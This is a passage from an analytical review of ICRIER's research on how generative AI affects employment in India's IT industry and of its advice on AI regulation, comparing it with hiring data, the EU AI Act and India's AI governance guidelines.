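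Industry figures cover the period since then. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* gives NASSCOM's totals. IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* and Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) give the changes in headcount at the five largest IT services firms. For the whole industry in mid-2026, there is only a forecast from the recruitment company HAN Digital, in *India's IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown* (2026).

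| Period | Whole industry | Five largest firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | up about 130,000, to 5.8 million | up 12,718 |
| 2025–26 | up 135,000, to 5.95 million (expected) | down more than 7,000 |
| April–September 2026 | up less than 70,000 (forecast) | up 16,055 |

The industry kept growing, as Mishra and colleagues said, but only by about 2% a year. The fall at the largest firms in 2025–26 came mainly from Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). TCS announced about 12,000 layoffs and, by Business Standard's later count, cut nearly 20,000 jobs. HAN Digital's forecast for April to September 2026 compares with about 95,000 additions in the same months of 2025.

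NASSCOM's president, Rajesh Nambiar, said in February 2026 that campus hiring had "come down significantly", which is consistent with the survey. By the autumn the big firms were recruiting graduates again. New graduates made up 60–65% of net additions to staff at the five largest firms between April and September, according to the research firm UnearthInsight. HCLTech hired 6,136 of them in the September quarter and reached a record headcount of 230,339, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter, Headcount Hits Record 2.3 Lakh* (2026).

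Mid-career workers now seem to be in more difficulty. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs were exceeding replacement hiring, especially among people with five to twelve years' experience in manual testing, application maintenance and support. The survey had found that mid-level employment was growing at more firms than were reducing it. One recruiter's account cannot overturn that finding, but it suggests that workers' risk depends on how routine their work is, and that seniority protects them less than the survey implied.

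### More exposed firms and younger workers

Other researchers have measured exposure and employment separately rather than asking the same manager about both. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* compares Indian IT services firms before and after generative AI arrived in 2022. Annual net hiring fell from 8.3% to 3.1% at highly exposed firms, while it stayed near 7.7% at engineering and research firms with low exposure. The estimated effect is close to zero and imprecise in the full sample. In a subsample with better data, firms one standard deviation more exposed cut net hiring by roughly four percentage points, which is statistically significant. Exposed firms were still growing, but more slowly than the others, contrary to what the survey's upward-sloping line would suggest.

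The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

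As in the Indian survey, the researchers found no widespread job losses in the American data and traced the gap mostly to reduced hiring. The two sets of results differ on exposed occupations. Employment of American workers of all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall. Young workers' employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI complements the worker. Mishra and colleagues combined both kinds of use in a single exposure score.

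The cause of the American gap is still in dispute. Google economists blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They present their figures as a description, not as an estimate of AI's effect. India's IT industry also differs from the American labour market because it sells mostly to foreign clients, who can move work to India or take it away.

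That possibility concerns the government's economists, who warn that foreign firms may no longer need India for much of this work. The survey would miss part of such a loss because it includes only firms that still exist. Mishra and colleagues argue that this limitation led them to underestimate job creation, because future startups will provide many of the new jobs. The direction of the bias is unknown, since the sample leaves out both closed firms and future ones.

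### AI and work outside the IT industry

On 4 November 2025, just as the fieldwork began, ICRIER held a webinar at which the speakers took a gloomier view. They were Daron Acemoglu and V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser. Rajora (2025), in *India Needs To Find Vocations Least Impacted By AI*, reported that both worried about AI that automates work instead of complementing people. Acemoglu argued that middle-skilled workers are still the comparative advantage of many developing countries, and that advanced AI could close the route to growth that India and South-East Asian countries have taken.

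Nageswaran said India needs to create eight million jobs a year and should make work such as elder care, counselling and plumbing more respectable. He thought large companies that already rely heavily on capital would become even less inclined to hire. NASSCOM expected the IT industry to add 135,000 jobs in 2025–26, less than 2% of the eight million Nageswaran said India needs. The industry matters more for its exports and the quality of its jobs than for the number of people it can employ.

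Malik and Jain (2026), in *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, cover the rest of the economy. They use national data on industries and occupations to divide it into four groups and assess each group's exposure to AI and capacity to adjust:

- In sectors that employ many people at low productivity, they see little risk of displacement for now. The greater danger is that workers there will miss out on the gains from AI.
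- In manufacturing, AI may automate some tasks while helping firms to upgrade and to sell services along with their goods.
- In knowledge-intensive services, AI may make workers more capable, but only if they acquire advanced skills.
- In public and social services, the gains in productivity may be very large.

This assessment looks at where AI could matter and does not measure jobs gained or lost, but it is a useful corrective to the survey report, in which Mishra and colleagues say their explanation is likely to apply beyond IT. Many Indians work in small informal businesses that have no legal or human resources department to cut and no foreign clients waiting for lower prices. Malik and Jain also argue that good outcomes depend on policy and institutions, whereas Mishra and colleagues expect market forces to produce most of the new jobs.

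### AI agents since the survey

Mishra and colleagues write that many of their conclusions would need to be reassessed if generative AI "evolves dramatically", or if companies deploy humanoid robots and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) at scale. In programming, generative AI has arguably already changed that much. The questionnaire's examples of generative AI are ChatGPT and Copilot, and in early 2026 many firms still used such tools mainly to help a developer with one step at a time. As of December 2026, AI agents, which plan and carry out a task themselves, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

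This weakens the case for augmentation in particular. A tool that drafts a function still needs a developer to fit it into a program, but an agent that delivers the working program can take over an assignment that a firm would once have given to a junior employee. Cheaper software could bring in many more orders, as the authors predict, and the hiring figures for mid-2026 show no collapse. But firms take time to change how they staff projects, so those figures may not yet reflect what agents can do. The firms' own forecasts in the survey may not either, because they were made before the latest agents existed. In those forecasts, 44% of firms expected no major change in their workforce over two years, 28% expected growth and 27% expected a decline.

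## Policy analysis and advice to government

ICRIER's advice on how to regulate AI rests mainly on expert argument. Kanwar's *Ethics and Governance of AI* summarises IPCIDE's four webinars on the subject and adds recommendations for India. A foreign academic gave the main talk at each webinar, Indian researchers responded, and Kanwar moderated. IPCIDE funded the report.

A report of this kind can show which arguments specialists find convincing, but it does not measure whether a rule prevents harm or what it costs a company. The speakers included no serving regulator or AI company, so the report also contains little about how rules work in practice. Kanwar credits many points to "the discussion", so it is often hard to tell whether a view belongs to the main speaker, a discussant or Kanwar.

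### The EU AI Act and its gap

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, opened the series by criticizing how the EU's AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built by other companies into their own products. Lawmakers first designed the Act around finished systems and sorted them by the risk of their intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so late in the process lawmakers added separate duties for its maker.

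These makers must document their models, give companies that build on them the information they need to comply, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its maker must also evaluate it, assess the dangers, track incidents and protect it against attack. Companies that build on a model have few duties unless their product falls into a high-risk category, such as software for screening job applicants.

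Kanwar's example is Character AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. In 2024, an American mother sued the company, alleging that a chatbot had led her son to kill himself. Under the Act, the maker of the model behind such a service might have to meet all the duties for systemic risk, but it would have to assess the dangers without knowing who would use the service or how. The company running the service can find this out, but it has few duties beyond basic transparency because the service is not tied to a high-risk field. Ebers concludes that the law places most of the duties on model makers, while much of the harm arises in the services that use their models.

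The gap is narrower than the example suggests. The Act also bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause serious harm, so a regulator would still have some power to act. Duties on model makers also help. If a maker trains its model to respond safely when a user mentions suicide, every service built on the model benefits, unless another developer modifies it and weakens the safeguard.

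Ebers also doubts that the companies in this chain will share enough information. A company that builds a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers, but the Act does not specify how much a model maker must disclose, whether its customers may audit the model, or who pays when something goes wrong. Only a few companies make the leading models, so a small developer often has to accept their terms.

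Kanwar wrote before the EU could enforce the duties on model makers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). This gives model makers much more reason to comply with their duties and to follow the voluntary code of practice that details them. But the new powers apply to the companies that already had most of the duties, so they do little about the gap Ebers described.

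### India's piecemeal rules

India has mostly amended existing rules. The government postponed a planned Digital India Act, and in February 2026 it changed the rules for online platforms to cover AI-generated content. Platforms must now remove deepfakes and similar material within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging them, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). This partly avoids the problem Ebers sees in Europe, because the duty falls on the company that spreads the harmful content, but it does not help someone denied a loan because of a faulty model. Kanwar lists liability, algorithmic accountability and transparency in automated decisions among the remaining gaps.

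MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published on 5 November 2025, set out the government's general approach. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". According to the official summary, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the drafting committee thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks. It recommended a review to find the gaps, followed by targeted amendments. It also proposed creating a national database of AI incidents and varying liability according to a company's role and the risk involved. Press Information Bureau (2025) explained in December that regulators for individual sectors remain responsible for enforcement.

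Kanwar's report does not discuss these guidelines, although MeitY published them eight days after the first webinar. This is a serious omission in a report on India's choices, and as a result Kanwar compares the EU's finished law with an outdated picture of Indian policy.

### Luca Belli on AI sovereignty

Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, approached the subject from the experience of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). Belli thinks a country also needs AI sovereignty, meaning the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI for itself. A country that only regulates may end up as a consumer of systems that others have built, which is the danger Belli sees for the EU. Belli lists eight things that a country needs:

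- rules for data that protect individuals and also let society use data as a shared resource
- research on algorithms, and oversight of their risks
- computing capacity
- affordable and reliable internet access
- a reliable electricity supply
- a population with the skills to produce technology as well as use it
- strong cybersecurity
- a legal and ethical framework that holds these together

Weakness in one area can undo strength in another. Brazil has invested heavily in computing and algorithms, but 78% of its people lack internet access good enough for full participation in the digital economy. Brazilian telecom companies also exempt certain services from data charges. This practice, called zero rating, draws users to a few foreign platforms, and AI services have begun to use it too. India banned zero rating in 2016, which was described at the webinar as an achievement because it let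 new Indian services compete on equal terms.

The BRICS countries have also taken different approaches. China classed data as a factor of production in 2019, alongside land, labour and capital, and combined regulation with industrial policy. India built digital public infrastructure such as UPI, which challenged Visa and Mastercard's hold on payments. Brazil's central bank runs a similar payment system, Pix, as a public service.

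Belli's list is a useful check on plans that consist mainly of buying chips, but it does not rank the eight items, so a finance minister cannot use it to choose between spending on computing and spending on broadband. It also conflicts with the suggestion elsewhere in Kanwar's report that India could save energy by adapting existing models instead of training very large new ones. If the existing models are foreign, adapting them leaves India dependent on their makers. Open models reduce this dependence because a country can download them and run them on its own computers.

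Kanwar is also sceptical of requiring companies to store Indian data in India, a popular way to pursue sovereignty. There is little evidence that local storage produces better AI, and without a comprehensive surveillance law it may make it easier for the police to obtain the data.

### Market power and public infrastructure

Much of IPCIDE's policy work reflects concern about dominant technology companies. Payal Malik and Gaurav Jakhu wrote a policy brief on ways to limit market power in data-driven markets, and the centre's researchers argued in newspaper articles for a stronger state role in digital markets, according to ICRIER's newsletter. On 29 January 2026, Shankar Maruwada spoke at an IPCIDE event on using digital public infrastructure to widen access to AI. The event's premise was that a few companies' control of computing power, data and platforms makes it harder for others to innovate.

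The government's IndiaAI Mission already offers subsidised access to more than 38,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI, and aims for 100,000. Kanwar supports public infrastructure but warns that it could create an "alt big tech" under state control. An official can cut off a startup that depends on government chips, much as a cloud company can by changing its terms. Kanwar calls for accountability, but the report does not specify who should decide which projects get the chips or how a rejected applicant could appeal.

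### Responsible AI in Indian conditions

Friederike Rohde of the Technical University of Berlin presented a framework of 19 criteria and 67 indicators for judging whether an AI system is sustainable. It covers social, ecological, economic and organisational matters, and companies can use it to assess themselves. The case for such measurement is stronger than some of the numbers in Kanwar's chapter, where Kanwar repeats a claim that a single AI query may use 500 millilitres of water. This is probably far too high, since the best-known estimate of half a litre, by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, was for ten to fifty GPT-3 responses.

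Jack Stilgoe of University College London described a large survey of AI researchers, many of whom thought the public would trust AI more if it understood AI better. The researchers supported public involvement in regulation but were less keen on it in the design and training of models. Kanwar objects that people may understand the technology well enough and still disagree about who gains from it. The report therefore recommends involving the public early, but does not specify which decisions should be shared or how.

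Fairness tests also need to suit India. Tests designed in the West often check for bias by race and gender, so a system could pass them and still treat people differently by caste, religion or language. Kanwar cites research in which facial recognition systems trained mostly on Western data made more errors on Indian faces, particularly in classifying gender. Better Indian datasets would help, but people who put their photographs online did not necessarily consent to their use in training facial recognition systems.

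### Recommendations and what India has done

In 2020, Kathuria and colleagues mostly wanted the government to help AI spread, with some safeguards. Kanwar's 2026 recommendations deal more with risk and regulators' capacity. The table compares the main recommendations with government action up to December 2026.

| Year | ICRIER's recommendation | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | One agency to coordinate work on AI | MeitY set up an inter-ministerial group in 2026 |
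| 2020 | A data strategy, with the data.gov.in website as a national resource for AI | The AIKosh platform offers over 9,500 datasets and 273 models |
| 2020 | More AI training in universities and closer links with industry | Programmes support 500 doctoral, 5,000 postgraduate and 8,000 undergraduate students |
| 2020 | Algorithmic impact assessments, carried out by ethics councils | The guidelines favour voluntary measures, audits and self-certification |
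| 2026 | Rules aimed at the highest risks | The guidelines call for an Indian system of risk classification |
| 2026 | Coordination among regulators | The new group leaves out the sectoral regulators |
| 2026 | Regulatory sandboxes | The guidelines plan pilots in high-risk fields |
| 2026 | Sustainability assessments for IndiaAI Mission projects | The guidelines encourage smaller, more efficient models |

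The government took six years to set up the coordinating agency recommended in 2020. Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* describes the new group as the "central institutional mechanism" for AI governance policy. Its tasks include assessing AI's effect on jobs and sorting uses of AI into those to deploy, pilot or defer, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. But its members do not include the central bank, the competition authority, the data protection board or the telecom and securities regulators. Kanwar worries about the overlapping powers of such bodies, so the group meets the 2020 recommendation better than the 2026 one.

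The government has done much of what ICRIER advised on data and skills, at least in outline. However, the number of datasets does not show whether they are good or whether anyone uses them. Supporting students is also different from training existing staff, which few firms in ICRIER's jobs survey had done widely.

The least progress has been on impact assessments. Kathuria and colleagues wanted ethics councils at publicly funded research centres to examine whether a system was fair. People harmed by it could challenge the result and seek compensation, and agencies would publish the assessments where feasible and invite comments. The guidelines recommend accessible complaint procedures, but a company that certifies itself has less reason to look for faults than an outside council would. The sustainability proposal has made no more progress, as none of the recommendations in the government's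 summary would make a sustainability assessment compulsory.

A sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. MeitY was already promoting sandboxes when it launched the guidelines (Press Information Bureau, 2025), so Kanwar was endorsing existing policy. Some of the 2020 advice also repeated earlier proposals. Kathuria and colleagues acknowledge that a government task force had already proposed a coordinating agency and that NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy had proposed the ethics councils.

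### Contact and influence

ICRIER's events, its paid work for MeitY and the NITI Aayog foreword to its 2020 report show that it has access to officials, but they don't show that it changed a government decision. In the foreword, Amitabh Kant endorsed more investment in AI but wrote only that he would "look forward to examining the recommendations".

The circular from the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation (EPFO) is even weaker evidence of influence. Its covering letter summarised the policy chapter in two general statements, one about the government's active role and the other about the need for practical recommendations. The letter did not mention the agency, the data strategy or the impact assessments, and it contained no request for action.

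A written submission would be better evidence of ICRIER's influence, because readers could compare it with the final policy. MeitY invited comments on a draft report about AI governance in January 2025, and the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, published its response. ICRIER does not appear to have published one, though it may have given its views privately. A simpler explanation for the overlap between ICRIER's advice and government policy is that both drew on the same official documents and international debates.

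### Whether India needs an AI law

The government's position on legislation has changed quickly. In December 2025, it told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reported that by April the new coordinating group was preparing to argue for a common legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. In July, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said the time had probably come for separate legislation.

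On 8 October, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It was to focus on safety and deepfakes, and Vaishnaw wanted a "techno-legal solution" in which industry would be mainly responsible for handling the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). MeitY attributed the paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported on 6 December in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

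The case for a comprehensive law starts with two problems that the government concedes in its summary of the guidelines. Voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable, and it is unclear how developers, deployers and users should share liability. Sectoral regulators can also miss a product that belongs to no sector. The central bank can supervise a lender's AI, but a companion chatbot like Character AI falls under neither the banking nor the telecom regulator. A small Indian developer also cannot force a foreign model maker to reveal how it tested its model, but a law could make disclosure a condition of doing business in India. ICRIER estimates that the country has about a fifth of the world's AI users, so most makers would have good reason to comply.

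Opponents can point to the EU, where lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models because the original design no longer fit the technology. A broad Indian law could become outdated as quickly. Indian regulators would also need technical staff to enforce it, and Kanwar doubts that they have enough. Small developers cannot spread compliance costs over as many customers as large companies can, so a demanding law might strengthen the firms whose power worries IPCIDE. Existing law covers fraud, misuse of personal data and much else, whether or not the offender uses AI.

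Kanwar favours a hybrid, with binding rules for high-risk uses and general principles for the rest. This would suit a country with limited regulatory capacity, but it could repeat the gap in European rules. If India defined high risk by the computing power used to train a model, the binding rules would cover the model behind a companion chatbot but might miss the service itself. Defining high risk by sector might also miss the service.

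A short law on liability and information sharing would address this problem more directly. It could require model makers to tell their customers about known dangers, and make the company that runs a service responsible for risks that only it can see. Regulators could enforce much of the law through complaints and lawsuits, without inspecting every model. The law would do less about dangers that arise before anyone builds a product, such as a model that helps criminals break into computer systems. Those dangers require testing by the maker or the state before release, which Kanwar's report hardly covers.
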